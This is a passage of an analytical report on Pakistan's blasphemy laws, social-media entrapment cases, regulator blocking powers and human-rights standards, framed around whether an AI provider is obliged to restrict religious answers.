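The prisoners claimed that investigators treated the screenshots as sufficient evidence and never properly examined the phones. A screenshot shows an image under a name and a time, but not who sent the image first or what the woman wrote to get the man to send it back. Examining both phones might reveal this, but the men said that nobody investigated the women.

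In one variation on the pattern, a civil engineer whom the National Commission calls Bahram never went to a meeting. A woman calling herself Imaan had kept pressing him over WhatsApp to send obscene material. In June 2023 an FIA team arrived at his home at dawn with a search warrant, and by 9:30 that morning there was an FIR against him.

These are prisoners' accounts, and a man facing a death sentence has a strong motive to say that somebody trapped him. But strangers in different jails told the same story, and there is some physical evidence of mistreatment. When one prisoner entered jail in December 2023, a medical officer recorded large bruises on his buttocks and shoulders and a history of police torture. Of the 93, 63 alleged torture in custody, and 60 said they had signed or thumbprinted blank paper. The FIA's representative told the National Commission that the agency follows the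 law and uses good forensic equipment.

### What happens in court

Junaid Hafeez's case shows how long an online accusation can last. He taught English literature at Bahauddin Zakariya University in Multan. In 2013, students accused him of uploading blasphemous material and making blasphemous remarks in lectures. Police registered the FIR and arrested him on 13 March, according to *Here's to looking at you, Junaid Hafeez* (Munawar, 2026). The head of his department, whom the students had also accused, left the country.

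His first lawyer dropped the case after receiving threats. The second, Rashid Rehman of the HRCP, reported that opposing lawyers had told him he would not live to attend the next hearing. Gunmen killed him in his office in May 2014. A court sitting inside a Multan prison sentenced Hafeez to death in December 2019.

Junaid Hafeez has been in custody for more than 13 years, and his appeal, filed in 2020, is still pending. At a hearing on 22 September 2026, the Lahore High Court asked the prosecution to address whether the main evidence, which is electronic and includes a Facebook page allegedly linked to Hafeez, is admissible (Yasif, 2026, *LHC seeks prosecution arguments on electronic evidence in Junaid Hafeez's appeal*). The judges also noticed that nobody had sent the parties formal notices since the appeal moved to Lahore in December 2021. They planned to continue on 7 October, then left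 the date open because the defence wanted more time.

Trial courts have also passed death sentences over private messages. In January 2022 a court in Rawalpindi sentenced Aneeqa Atiq, a Muslim woman, to death after a complaint by a man she had met through an online game. She said he had drawn her into a discussion of religion in revenge after she rejected him. In September 2024 a court in Islamabad sentenced Shagufta Kiran, a Christian, to death over a post in a WhatsApp group. Her lawyer said she had forwarded it without reading it. Higher courts often overturn trial courts' blasphemy convictions.

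The Supreme Court's ruling on the Ayub brothers, announced on 7 October 2026, is the most worrying recent decision for anyone with an online account in their own name. The prosecution relied on a seized laptop and a website registered to Qaiser Ayub. Qaiser said that he had closed the site in 2009 and that an acquaintance later revived it, leaving his name in the copyright details. IANS's *Lawyers condemn Pakistan SC's 'devastating' decision to uphold Christian man's death sentence* (2026) quotes Nasir Saeed, who runs a legal aid group, asking how evidence too weak to convict one brother could justify a death sentence for the other. The court did have a basis for distinguishing them, since only Qaiser's name was on the site, but a name on a website is weak proof of who wrote a page.

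Other judges have demanded more proof. In October 2026 the Lahore High Court overturned a life sentence for desecrating the Quran and held that a burnt copy alone could not prove a deliberate act (Yasif, 2026, *LHC acquits Quran desecration convict, cites lack of proof*). Trial courts in the same city acquitted two Christian men within a fortnight that summer. A third Christian man, Amir Peter, who was 61 and had advanced dementia, died in custody on 1 July after nearly a year awaiting trial.

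About 80% of blasphemy appeals end in acquittal, according to a 2015 report by the International Commission of Jurists that Munawar cites. The rate for other crimes in Punjab's appeal courts was 69%, so much of the figure reflects the general weakness of criminal convictions there, though people often quote it as evidence that the charges are false. The high acquittal rate is also of limited help to defendants, because an acquittal can take as long as a sentence. The Lahore High Court acquitted Zafar Bhatti in 2025, 13 years after he was accused.

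Courts also often acquit those who attack people accused of blasphemy. On 9 July 2026 the Supreme Court acquitted three men sentenced to death for burning a Christian couple alive in 2014, Christian Daily International reported.

### Accusations for money and land

An accuser can profit even if the accused is never convicted. Human Rights Watch interviewed 14 people who had been accused of blasphemy, and two dozen lawyers, officials and others, mainly in Punjab. Several of the 14 had lost a house, a shop or farmland.

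Maryam, a Christian seamstress in Lahore district, had repeatedly refused to sell her house to a neighbour. In April 2023 a crowd gathered at her door and accused her of burning a page of the Quran. The neighbour said he had seen the page burn. Maryam said the only evidence was some paper too charred to identify. Estate agents began calling within days, and she sold the house for much less than its market price.

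The case of Abbas, a Shia trader in Gujranwala, is more relevant to an AI provider. He was in dispute with a supplier over 2 million rupees (about $7,000). The supplier went to the police with video clips that Abbas had shared on WhatsApp almost six months earlier, and complained that the clips insulted the Prophet's wife. Abbas said they showed a cleric's sermon and never mentioned her. The police demanded 50,000 rupees not to register an FIR, and the supplier offered to withdraw his complaint if Abbas dropped the debt. Abbas agreed because he feared what would happen if the accusation became public.

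Fourteen interviews cannot establish how common such motives are. A defence lawyer told Human Rights Watch that almost all accusations have personal motives, mostly economic, but his clients are the people most likely to say so. In 2014, the Supreme Court similarly attributed most blasphemy cases to false accusations arising from property disputes and other vendettas.

A senior police officer admitted to the researchers that police are under great pressure to register even blatantly false cases. He said police, prosecutors and judges fear becoming the next target if they call an accusation false. An innocent user therefore cannot rely on the first official who sees the evidence to dismiss the accusation.

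### The inquiries into organised accusation

In January 2024 the Special Branch, an intelligence division of the police in Punjab, gave the provincial government and the FIA's director a report called "The Blasphemy Business". It described an organised group that trapped people through social media and extorted money from them, with the help of FIA officers. The group was reportedly behind 90% of the blasphemy cases that the FIA had registered since 2021. Human Rights Watch describes the case of a blind man whose family could not pay the 1.4 million rupees (about $5,000) demanded for the FIA to declare him innocent.

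The National Commission's findings, published that October, supported the Special Branch. The Commission called for a multi-agency investigation team, forensic analysis of phones and an inquiry into the private complainants. It also found that investigators were ignoring the minimum-rank rule for cases under 295-C.

In January 2025 Dawn reported that senior FIA officers had admitted that such networks existed. A circular from the agency's cybercrime wing reportedly warned staff against colluding with them and banned raids and FIRs without prior approval.

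The courts came closest to a full investigation. Families brought a petition in August 2024, and Justice Sardar Ejaz Ishaq Khan of the Islamabad High Court ordered the government to form an inquiry commission. On 24 July 2025 two other judges of the court suspended his order. It was still suspended in August 2026, when the families complained that the court kept cancelling hearings. They were hoping for progress at a hearing listed for 9 September.

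According to Ahsan, the families also said that a Senate committee had let people linked to the alleged network present their side in July 2026 but had not offered the families the same chance. They cited government reports that more than 120 of those trapped had won bail or acquittal, while about 300 in Punjab were still in prison. IANS wrote in October that, according to an HRCP report, nobody had yet investigated the network's alleged organisers. Three official or judicial efforts had described the practice in some detail or called for a full inquiry, but the inquiry had not happened.

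### The fall in 2026

Registered blasphemy cases fell by about two thirds in 2026, and violence fell more sharply. ACLED, which records political violence, counted an average of more than seven riots or attacks over blasphemy a year from 2021 to 2024, but only one in the twelve months before August 2026.

Shahzad and colleagues attribute the change to a crackdown on Islamist groups. Government and security sources told them that the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, had overseen the crackdown. The main target was Tehreek-e-Labbaik Pakistan (TLP), a party the government banned in late 2025. The authorities jailed many of its leaders, sealed its mosques and froze its bank accounts.

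In 2011 a police bodyguard killed Salmaan Taseer, the governor of Punjab, for supporting Asia Bibi. The TLP grew out of the campaign around the bodyguard, whom the state hanged. Bibi was acquitted in 2018, but the movement that wanted her dead went on to become the largest of the fundamentalist groups. Many analysts suspect that the army helped create it as a check on civilian governments.

Reuters attributes the reversal mainly to diplomatic, economic and security concerns rather than to the blasphemy laws themselves. Munir wants better relations with the West and more foreign investment. Officials feared that the TLP's hostility to France and other European countries would cost Pakistan its duty-free access to the EU, which buys almost a third of its exports. The Trump administration had raised the treatment of Christians. Pakistan had also fallen out with the Afghan Taliban, and insurgents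 at home were recruiting from the same pool of radical young men as the banned groups. Much of this account comes from anonymous sources and analysts, and the army did not comment.

The government describes its policy as a matter of public order. Talal Chaudhry, the minister of state for the interior, told Reuters that the government and the army agreed on crushing any group that tries to hold the country "hostage to its dictates". Punjab officials credit a new procedure in which police register an FIR as soon as someone brings a blasphemy complaint. Police made the change because their earlier attempts at informal mediation gave crowds time to gather.

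The procedure may well have saved lives, but it is an odd explanation for a fall in registered cases. If police register every complaint at once, the number of FIRs should rise unless fewer people complain. The crackdown on the groups that organise complainants is a better explanation. When the accuser has only a screenshot, immediate registration also removes the chance that a sensible officer will settle the matter before it becomes a criminal case.

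In July 2026 a crowd of hundreds in Karachi threatened a Christian family of four women and a child. A police officer, Sanghaar Ali Malik, quoted the Quran to the crowd and promised an investigation, and people went home. He thought the absence of the usual instigators helped. An initial inquiry later found the blasphemy accusation false.

Later events have been less encouraging. On 9 October, police in Narang Mandi, Punjab, registered an FIR against Kamran Gill Masih, a Christian, over a video he allegedly shared on social media. Somebody set fire to his clinic, and Christian families fled, according to IANS's *Christian man's clinic torched, families flee after blasphemy allegation in Pakistan's Punjab* (2026). On 20 November, Sherazi's *توہین رسالت کیس کا بڑا فیصلہ* (2026) reported a new death sentence for blasphemy.

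Arrests over online speech have also continued. In July a court sent the YouTuber Rehan Tariq to jail in a blasphemy case after six days of police questioning, according to The Express Tribune's *YouTuber remanded in judicial custody* (2026).

Ihsan Ghani, a former head of counter-terrorism, warned Reuters that the TLP could return at full strength if it became politically useful again. The army has changed its mind about the group before. After TLP riots in 2017, the army chief at the time called the protesters "our own people".

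### Estimating the risk to a user

The wording of Section 295-C did not change between 2020 and 2026, but the number of people in prison on blasphemy charges rose from a small number to more than 750, and then registered cases fell by two thirds. The danger depended much less on the wording than on whether a private network was looking for targets, whether FIA officers were cooperating with it, and what the army thought of the TLP. A lawyer who estimated the danger from the text alone would have given the same answer every year.

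The record also suggests that a broad refusal would protect few users. In the cases that the National Commission studied, the dangerous material was usually an image that the accuser had supplied and the victim then forwarded. An assistant's refusal to summarise a critical biography would not have helped those men. Nor would it stop an accuser from fabricating a screenshot.

Scholarship is not necessarily safe. Hafeez was an academic who encouraged critical thinking, and his own students accused him. The student in Lahore could face the same danger if a classmate with a grudge saw the summary. But that danger would come from the classmate and the police response, and the provider could not remove it by writing more carefully about the Prophet's biographers.

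Relaxing a restriction because of the 13 cases would be just as unwise. That number probably excludes many federal cybercrime cases, and the policy behind it could change faster than a provider can retrain a model. Any assessment of enforcement needs a date, and a Pakistani lawyer should revise it, particularly if the government lifts the ban on the TLP or the Islamabad High Court revives the inquiry.

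## Establishing what the state can demand of an AI provider

Pakistani police have arrested many people over what they wrote or forwarded, but those arrests do not show that an AI company must withhold anything. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of a Pakistani order or bill aimed at what chatbots write about religion. An unpublished order is possible, since companies and regulators do not always disclose their dealings. The state also has broad powers over online content, which it has used to block YouTube, Wikipedia and TikTok.

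### An offence, a duty and an order

Around 1 December 2026, the PTA warned the public against posting or sharing blasphemous material. Its notice told people to report content to the PTA to have it blocked, and to the NCCIA to request a criminal investigation (Khan, 2026, *PTA warns against posting or sharing blasphemous content on social media*). Online services also have general duties that apply before anyone complains. A provider could easily confuse blocking law, criminal law and these general duties.

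| | Criminal offence | General duty | Specific order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Section 295-C | Not knowingly hosting content that breaks local law | A direction to remove a particular page |
| Applies to | Whoever speaks or writes | Social media companies and other service providers | The company or user who controls the content |
| Who enforces it | Police or the NCCIA, then the courts | The PTA | The PTA, sometimes on instructions from a court or the government |
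| Known use against an AI company in Pakistan | None | None | None |

Section 295-C punishes speakers and does not require companies to install a filter. A company could still be charged if a prosecutor treated it as the author of an answer, and being abroad would not necessarily protect it. The Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act 2016 (PECA) covers offences under the Act committed outside Pakistan if they affect a person or data inside the country, according to the Commonwealth's summary of the law, *Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act*.

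The November arrest over chatbot queries about bombs likewise targeted a user. Mahmood reported that it followed a complaint from the AI service. The arrest involved no demand that the provider change its answers.

### The PTA's blocking power

Section 37 of PECA, as reproduced by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, allows "the Authority" (the PTA until 2025) to remove or block "an information through any information system". The Authority may do so if it considers this necessary in the interest of the glory of Islam, national security, public order, or decency and morality, among other grounds.

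The procedure is in the Ministry of Information Technology and Telecommunication's *Removal and Blocking of Unlawful Online Content (Procedure, Oversight and Safeguards) Rules* (2021). Under the ministry's final draft, content falls under "glory of Islam" if it "constitutes an act" that is an offence under the Penal Code chapter containing the blasphemy offences. The PTA decides this without a trial and looks mainly at the content, not the writer's intent, so it could order the removal of an honest historian's text that would not support a conviction under Section 295-A.

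Under the draft, a typical order goes through these steps:

1. A person or government body complains, or the PTA acts on its own initiative.
2. The PTA hears the affected parties and decides within 30 days.
3. It sends a written direction with its legal grounds. The direction must identify the content by its web address "or other unique identifier".
4. The company has 48 hours to comply, or 12 in an emergency. The definition of an emergency specifically mentions blasphemous content.
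5. If the company does not comply, the PTA gives it another 48 hours to put things right and explain itself.
6. After "systematic failure" to comply, the PTA can slow the service down or block all of it. It must also block a service when a court or the federal government directs it to.

Under the broader general duties, companies must not knowingly host or publish content that violates local law, and must give investigators user data in decrypted, readable form. Social media companies with more than half a million users in Pakistan must also register, appoint a local compliance officer and use suitable moderation methods, including AI. The maximum fine is 500 million rupees (about $1.8 million).

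The draft rules gave large companies six months to open an office in Pakistan, but the final rules, which the ministry notified in October 2021, required one only "as and when feasible", Dawn reported. A provider should check any deadline or duty against the notified text.

### The 2025 amendments

The *Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) transferred these powers to the new Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority. Older rules still apply where they are consistent with the amended law.

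The new authority can order social media platforms to remove content on a further list of grounds. The first covers content "against the ideology of Pakistan, etc.", and it is hard to see what that would exclude. The ground closest to blasphemy is narrower and covers incitement to religious hatred and contempt in order to stir up violence or cause internal disturbance. A summary of a critical biography would not normally fit that description. Amnesty International criticised the amendments for letting officials remove and block content "based on vague criteria".

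The authority can also require a platform to enlist (register) on whatever conditions it considers appropriate. This power may matter most to an AI provider, because the authority could make a religious filter a condition of registration without identifying any unlawful answer.

It is unclear who now holds the blocking power. The 2025 Act keeps the PTA in charge "till the establishment of the Authority". The government appointed the authority's first chairman and board in March 2026, but in July the authority still had no budget, office or staff (Nasir, 2026, *Pakistan's New Social Media Regulator Still Has No Budget or Office*). In October the interior ministry appointed another chairman (Mahmood, 2026, *Azfar Ali Nasir appointed chairman of Pakistan’s social media regulatory authority*).

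If the March appointments "established" the authority, the PTA's interim power may have ended then. A court could instead decide that a body without staff or an office has not yet been established. The PTA's December notice shows that it still considers itself responsible for blocking. A provider that receives an order from either body should ask for the order's legal basis.

### Whether the powers reach a private answer

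Section 37, read literally, probably covers the student's summary, because the summary is information that the student gets through an information system. The draft rules define "online content" just as broadly and do not require it to have an audience.

The procedure fits a private answer much less well. The answer has no public web address, though the provider's servers may store it under an internal identifier. The PTA would learn of it only if the student, or somebody with access to the student's account, reported it. Even if the PTA then had that answer removed, the assistant could write a similar one a minute later. To prevent this, the PTA would have to order the company to refuse a class of future requests, and the power to remove or block identified content does not obviously extend that far.

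The state's power over social media platforms depends on how the law defines a platform. One part of the definition covers services where people open accounts primarily to post or share their own content, which includes Facebook but not a homework assistant. Another part covers services that let users "generate content that can be viewed, posted or shared by other users", which could include an assistant with public conversation links or group chats. Grok, xAI's chatbot, posts replies publicly on the social network X, so it is a much easier target than an assistant that answers only in private.

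The duty not to knowingly host unlawful content is also hard to apply, because a provider doesn't usually know what its assistant is about to write. But the rules' exemption for automatic storage protects services that pass on other people's messages, so it may not cover an assistant's answers.

There appear to be no reported Pakistani rulings on any of these questions:

- Does a private answer count as online content that the PTA can order a company to remove?
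- Is a general-purpose assistant a social media platform?
- Can an order cover answers that the assistant has not yet written?
- Who is the speaker for the purposes of Section 295-C: the company, the user or both?
- Did the PTA lose its blocking power in March 2026?

The validity of the rules was also disputed from the start. Petitions against them were pending in the Islamabad High Court in October 2021, according to Digital Rights Monitor, a Pakistani website on internet policy. Any opinion that Pakistani law "requires" an assistant to refuse is therefore a prediction about how officials and judges would answer these questions.

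### YouTube, Wikipedia and TikTok

Pakistan blocked YouTube in September 2012 over the trailer for *Innocence of Muslims*, an American film that insulted Muhammad and set off deadly protests. The government wanted the video removed, but Google, which owns YouTube, had no local version of the site for Pakistan and left the video up. The block lasted until January 2016, when Google launched a Pakistani version. The PTA said it could now ask Google to restrict access to offending material, and Google said it would review such requests.

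Pakistan blocked Wikipedia for a few days from about 3 February 2023. The PTA had demanded that the site remove what the regulator called sacrilegious content. Dawn reported that the PTA first slowed the service for 48 hours and threatened a full block, saying that Wikipedia had neither complied nor come to a hearing. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, replied that it does not decide what volunteers include in articles. On 6 February Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif ordered access restored, after a committee of ministers concluded that blocking the whole site was not a suitable way to restrict some of its content. The Foundation is not known to have removed anything in return.

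The PTA had also sent notices to Wikipedia and Google in December 2020. It complained, among other things, that Google's results for a search on the present caliph of Islam pointed to the leader of an Ahmadi community. This is perhaps the closest precedent for an AI assistant, because the complaint was partly about how a company's own system answered a question.

Pakistan banned TikTok four times in 2020 and 2021, mainly over videos that officials or petitioners considered indecent:

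| Start of ban | Ordered by | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | PTA | 10 days |
| March 2021 | Peshawar High Court | 3 weeks |
| June 2021 | Sindh High Court | A few days |
| July 2021 | PTA | 4 months |

The PTA lifted its own two bans after TikTok promised stricter moderation. In 2024 a lawyer petitioned the Peshawar High Court for a permanent ban, this time citing blasphemy as well. According to Digital Rights Monitor, TikTok answered that it had given the PTA a special portal for reporting such content and that the PTA had not recently sent it any directives about blasphemy. TikTok was offering to review whatever the PTA identified, but the petitioner wanted it to stop such videos from appearing at all.

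By then TikTok was complying with nearly all of the PTA's requests. In 2024 it blocked 24,800 of 25,267 flagged items, or 98%, according to Profit's *PTA blocks 1.3 million URLs for offensive content amid TikTok controversy*. Only 1,393 of the blocked items concerned the glory of Islam. This compliance did not prevent the petition, and the PTA still urged the company to improve its detection of objectionable content.

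### What the blocking totals show

*Over 1.4m links blocked as part of actions against unlawful online content* (Haroon, 2026) reports that the PTA told the Lahore High Court in January 2026 that it had blocked more than 1.4 million links. Most were blocked under the decency and morality category. About 109,000 contained anti-religious material, compared with 96,622 blocked under the "glory of Islam" category as of July 2024. If the two categories are the same, the PTA blocked roughly 700 more such links a month between those dates.

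Of the links reviewed, 94% were blocked on TikTok, 86% on Facebook, 62% on X and 99% on miscellaneous other sites. The PTA can't easily block a single page on a site that encrypts its traffic, because the network operator sees which site a person visits but not which page. The PTA must either ask the company to hide the page or block the whole site itself. The lower rate on X is probably due at least partly to the company's refusals.

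Pakistan's government blocked X from February 2024 to May 2025, citing national security and the company's failure to follow its directives. It restored access during fighting with India. The timing suggests that the state's need for the platform mattered more than any change in the company's compliance.

An AI assistant is even harder to block selectively than X, because every answer reaches users through the same encrypted service, whether the subject is calculus or the Prophet's biography. If the PTA wants to stop some answers and the provider won't help, the PTA's only practical option is to slow or block the entire assistant.

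### Orders against chatbots in other countries

Turkey was the first country to censor an AI chatbot's output by court order, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok*. On 9 July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts on the grounds that they insulted religious values, President Erdoğan and the founder of the republic. The authorities had identified about 50 posts. A statement on Grok's account said that xAI was removing inappropriate posts and had taken action to ban hate speech. Grok remained available in Turkey.

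This order was close to an ordinary takedown, since the posts were public and the authorities could list them. But xAI also said it could update the model in response to what users found. A court order about 50 posts in one country can therefore contribute to a change that affects every user, even if the court didn't ask for one.

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether in January 2026, after people used it to make sexual images of real individuals from their photographs. The blocks went ahead even though X had limited image generation to paying users by 9 January, according to news agency headlines carried by Arab News. By 2 February Indonesia had said it would restore access. The two governments objected to what the tool could do, so removing a list of existing images would not have met their objection. A Pakistani regulator could make a similar argument about an assistant that can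 write insults to the Prophet, although a fake nude image of an identifiable woman does much more direct harm.

Pakistan did not follow them. It had announced no formal move against Grok by the time Jalil wrote *Is Pakistan Considering Restrictions on GROK?*, which calls for binding AI safety rules, including "localized safety filters" for global platforms. Jalil was writing about abuse of women and children, but a filter built for that purpose could later be extended to religious content.

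Later Pakistani proposals have had other targets. In June 2026 the Punjab government drafted a law against AI deepfakes of performers (Fatima, 2026, *Punjab Proposes Jail Time and Heavy Fines for AI Deepfakes of Artists*). In November the federal government planned to make major social media platforms, streaming services and prominent creators register with the new authority, according to Journalism Pakistan's *Social media registration plan raises journalism concerns*. Providers should watch the second proposal closely because its final wording could cover assistants with sharing features.

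### What the provider could do

| Choice | What the student in Lahore gets | Main drawback for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for an order | The full summary, for now | As little as 12 hours to respond when an order comes |
| Contest the order | The full summary, unless the provider loses or the PTA blocks the service meanwhile | Slow courts and an appeal tribunal that may not exist |
| Comply narrowly | Everything except the content in the order | Further requests are likely |
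| Accept a block | Nothing without a VPN | Loss of the market for an unknown period |
| Withdraw | Nothing, perhaps even with a VPN | Loss of the market by its own decision |

Waiting for a written order is the sensible starting point because no order is known to exist. An order would also give the provider specific content, legal grounds and a person to argue with, which it wouldn't have if it guessed what the PTA might want. But the provider needs to prepare while it waits, because a company that has no Pakistani lawyer when a 12-hour deadline arrives will probably remove far more than the order covers.

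Opponents can contest the content rules before the PTA issues any order. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on free expression and privacy, publicly asked the government to rescind the 2020 version. The ministry's 2021 replacement kept the same main powers. Once an order arrives, a company can argue its case at the hearing and ask the PTA for a review within 30 days. The 2025 Act adds an appeal to a special tribunal and then to the Supreme Court, but the government had not set up the tribunal as of July 2026. Skipping the hearing, as Wikipedia reportedly did, gives the PTA an easy reason to treat the company as uncooperative.

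Narrow compliance means removing only the identified answer or shared link, and only in Pakistan. A provider goes beyond this if it extends the order to all similar requests. If a company receives an order about one insulting poem and then refuses to provide any critical history of early Islam, most of that restriction is the company's own choice.

A block and a withdrawal both leave the student without the assistant, but the government has to decide on a block and answer for it. The public can see who imposed it, and ministers can reverse it, as they did with Wikipedia. Withdrawal avoids a long dispute, and threatening it may give a company some influence. Spotify said in 2025 that it was considering leaving Turkey after a minister accused it of hosting playlists that offended religious values. An AI company's threat to leave would carry less weight if students could switch to a competitor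 the same day.

### Whether a restricted service is better than none

A provider that wants to restrict its assistant will often argue that a block would be worse for users. A filter would deny the student only the biography, while a block by the PTA would also take away the calculus. Most people in Pakistan will never ask an assistant about the biography, and many may rely on one for work or medical questions. The ministers who reversed the Wikipedia block reasoned similarly when they decided that some of the site's pages did not justify blocking all of it.

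The argument depends heavily on how long a block would last. Suppose a filter would refuse 1% of requests (an invented figure) and every request matters equally. A three-day block, like Wikipedia's, would harm users as much as 300 days of the filter, and a block of three years and four months, like YouTube's, as much as 333 years of it. The filter is therefore much better than a repeat of the YouTube block, but worse than a repeat of the Wikipedia block if the filter stays in place for more than ten months. Filters tend to stay because nobody in the company wants to be responsible for removing one.

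Some requests matter more than others, however. A student can get help with calculus from a textbook or another assistant, but a reliable account of a disputed religious question may be hard to find in Pakistan. A block also affects everyone, including influential people who will complain, while a filter mostly affects historians, religious minorities and people with doubts about their faith, who would take a risk by complaining publicly.

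The threat of a block also has to be real. YouTube, Wikipedia and TikTok all faced demands before they were blocked, but no one is known to have made a similar demand of an AI assistant in Pakistan. A provider that adds a filter now withholds some answers to avoid a block that nobody has threatened. It also shows the PTA that filtering is technically possible, which makes a broader filter harder to refuse later.

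The argument for complying is much stronger if the PTA issues a written order, has the legal power to do so, threatens a block that could last for months, and would accept a small change. Removing one shared answer to keep the assistant available to millions of people could then be a reasonable trade for users, if it is also compatible with human rights standards. A company that refuses a whole subject in advance because its lawyers are nervous about Section 295-C cannot justify that refusal in the same way.

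## Testing the law against human rights standards

In June 2010 Pakistan ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty whose Article 19 protects freedom of expression. Section 295-C fails the treaty's test, mainly because it carries a mandatory death sentence and covers remarks that endanger nobody. Section 298-C fails because it applies only to Ahmadis. A provider that relies on these conclusions should know that Pakistan's government disputes them and that a European court has upheld a conviction for disparaging Muhammad.

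When Pakistan ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply Article 19 only where the article did not conflict with its constitution and Sharia law. Several governments objected that this left the extent of its commitment unclear. Pakistan withdrew the reservation in September 2011. *Reservations and Declarations*, a compilation of states' statements about the treaty, lists only two that Pakistan kept, on equality between men and women and on political participation.

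The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors the treaty. Its interpretations carry great weight but do not bind states as a court judgment would. As of 2024, Pakistan had not joined the separate protocol that lets individuals complain to the Committee, so a person convicted under 295-C could not ask it for a ruling.

### The test for restricting speech

Article 19 covers receiving information as well as expressing it, so it protects the student in Lahore who only wants to read a summary. It also covers teaching, religious discussion and deeply offensive speech. In the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), the Committee explains the three conditions that a restriction must meet under Article 19(3):

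1. A published law provides for the restriction, and it is precise enough for people to know what they may say and for officials to know what they may punish.
2. The restriction serves the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. The restriction is necessary and proportionate. It must work, no milder measure would do, and the benefit must justify the loss.

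The state has to prove all this, including "a direct and immediate connection" between the speech and the threat. For example, the Committee accepted Canada's transfer of a teacher to a non-teaching job after he had published material hostile to a religious community, because the transfer protected children of that faith in the school district. But it rejects a ban on commercial advertising in one language to protect another if the state could do so without restricting speech.

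### Applying the test to Section 295-C

Pakistan has published section 295-C, but the text does not define "defiles" or mention intent. Vague wording does not always breach human rights standards, because courts can narrow it over time. But forty years after parliament passed 295-C, Pakistani courts have still not settled whether a historian writing in good faith can commit the offence.

Even the Committee's experts have had trouble establishing what the blasphemy laws currently provide. At a review of Pakistan in October 2024, one of them said that recent amendments had raised the penalty for critical remarks about holy persons to life imprisonment, according to UN Geneva's *Experts of the Human Rights Committee Express Satisfaction at “A” Grading* (2024). The bill containing those amendments never took effect. The Government of Pakistan's *Replies of Pakistan to the list of issues* (2024)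 did not make this clear, since they state that the bill "was passed into law, and lapsed".

The section's aim is also questionable. Article 19(3) does not list the honour of a religious figure as a ground for restricting speech. It does list the rights of others, and the Committee accepts that "others" can include members of a religious community, but a Muslim who reads an insult to Muhammad can still practise Islam. Public morals are another possible ground, but the Committee requires such limits to draw on more than one tradition. Pakistan's best argument is public order. Its delegation told the Committee that restrictions on speech prevent hate speech that could threaten social harmony. This aim is real, since people have died in riots over alleged blasphemy.

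Section 295-C restricts far more speech than that aim requires, including private remarks that could not start a riot. Other sections already punish deliberate insults to religion, and the electronic crimes law covers online hate speech. Pakistan would have to show what 295-C prevents that these laws do not.

The death penalty makes section 295-C disproportionate however its wording is read. Article 6 of the Covenant allows countries that keep the death penalty to use it only for the "most serious crimes". The UN Human Rights Committee's *Concluding observations on the initial report of Pakistan* (2017) limits these to crimes involving intentional killing and adds that a death sentence must never be mandatory. Section 295-C punishes remarks, which involve no killing, and death is the only sentence a judge can impose. At the 2024 review, an expert complained that the delegation had not answered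 questions about the death penalty and blasphemy.

The government told the Committee that, as safeguards, a senior police officer now conducts the first inquiry and two High Court judges must confirm a death sentence. But its own figures for the provincial police from 2018 to 2023 show 748 complaints and 747 prosecutions. Unless officials counted every registered complaint as a prosecution, the first inquiry stopped almost no prosecutions. The figures also show 64 acquittals and 9 convictions, so 88% of the people whose cases reached a verdict were acquitted and should probably never have faced trial.

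### Applying the test to Section 298-C

Some parts of Section 298-C, such as the ban on calling the Ahmadi faith Islam, are clear enough to pass the first condition, but the final clause, on outraging Muslims' feelings, is too vague to pass.

When Pakistan's Supreme Court upheld the restrictions on Ahmadis in 1993, it compared Islamic terms to trademarks, which stop one company from passing off its goods as another's. A defender could likewise say that the section prevents deception. The comparison is weak because Ahmadis sincerely consider themselves Muslims, and the state could use ordinary fraud law against anyone who deceived people for gain.

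Even with better drafting, the section would violate the Covenant, which forbids speech laws that discriminate between religions. The government told the Committee that the blasphemy laws apply to every citizen "without any prejudice". That fairly describes who can be guilty under 295-C, which covers "whoever" defiles the Prophet's name, but it cannot be true of 298-C.

In 2017 the Committee told Pakistan to repeal all its blasphemy laws or amend them to comply with the Covenant. It repeated the recommendation in November 2024, according to Morning Star News' *UN Body Urges Pakistan to End or Amend Blasphemy Laws*. A provider could serve a legitimate part of Pakistan's stated aim for 295-C with a narrow rule against inciting religious violence. Even a narrow version of 298-C would be unacceptable, because it would still treat Ahmadis differently.

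### Incitement and the Rabat threshold

Article 20 of the Covenant also requires states to prohibit the promotion of national, racial or religious hatred if it amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". General Comment 34 states that blasphemy laws are incompatible with the Covenant except in the circumstances that Article 20 covers, and even then they must pass the test in Article 19(3). States may not use blasphemy laws to punish criticism of religious leaders or commentary on doctrine, and a summary of a critical biography of Muhammad is commentary of this kind.

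Lawyers often use OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2013) to separate incitement from mere offence. The plan came out of expert workshops that the UN human rights office held in 2011 and 2012, and it sets a six-part threshold. According to Faith4Rights (2022), a UN initiative for religious groups, a statement should meet all six parts before a state treats it as a crime. The table applies the six parts to the student's request and to an invented request from a preacher who wants a post urging followers to burn Ahmadi homes that night.

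| Part | The preacher's post | The student's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A sectarian riot is under way | A university essay |
| Speaker | A preacher with a large following | A student without one |
| Intent | To have people attack Ahmadis | To report a biographer's argument |
| Content and form | A direct call to burn homes | A neutral summary |
| Extent | Thousands of readers | One reader |
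| Likelihood of harm, including how soon | High, within hours | None apparent |

An assistant should refuse the preacher everywhere, so no geofence is necessary.

A poem mocking Muhammad is harder to judge, because it might horrify believers and the user might post it to provoke them. But the threshold concerns danger to the group the speech attacks, and here the poet is the person most likely to suffer violence. The poem does not meet the threshold unless it also urges people to hate or harm Muslims. A provider might still decline to write it under a worldwide policy against abuse, but should not call it incitement.

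The Rabat threshold applies to criminal offences. A milder measure, such as a court order to hide one post for a few days during a riot, could satisfy Article 19(3) even if the post's author had committed no crime.

### What the standards ask of a company

The Covenant binds states, so a company cannot breach it directly. The main standard for companies is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), under which companies should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm they are involved in. The principles are not a treaty, but the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously, as Privacy International's *United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* notes.

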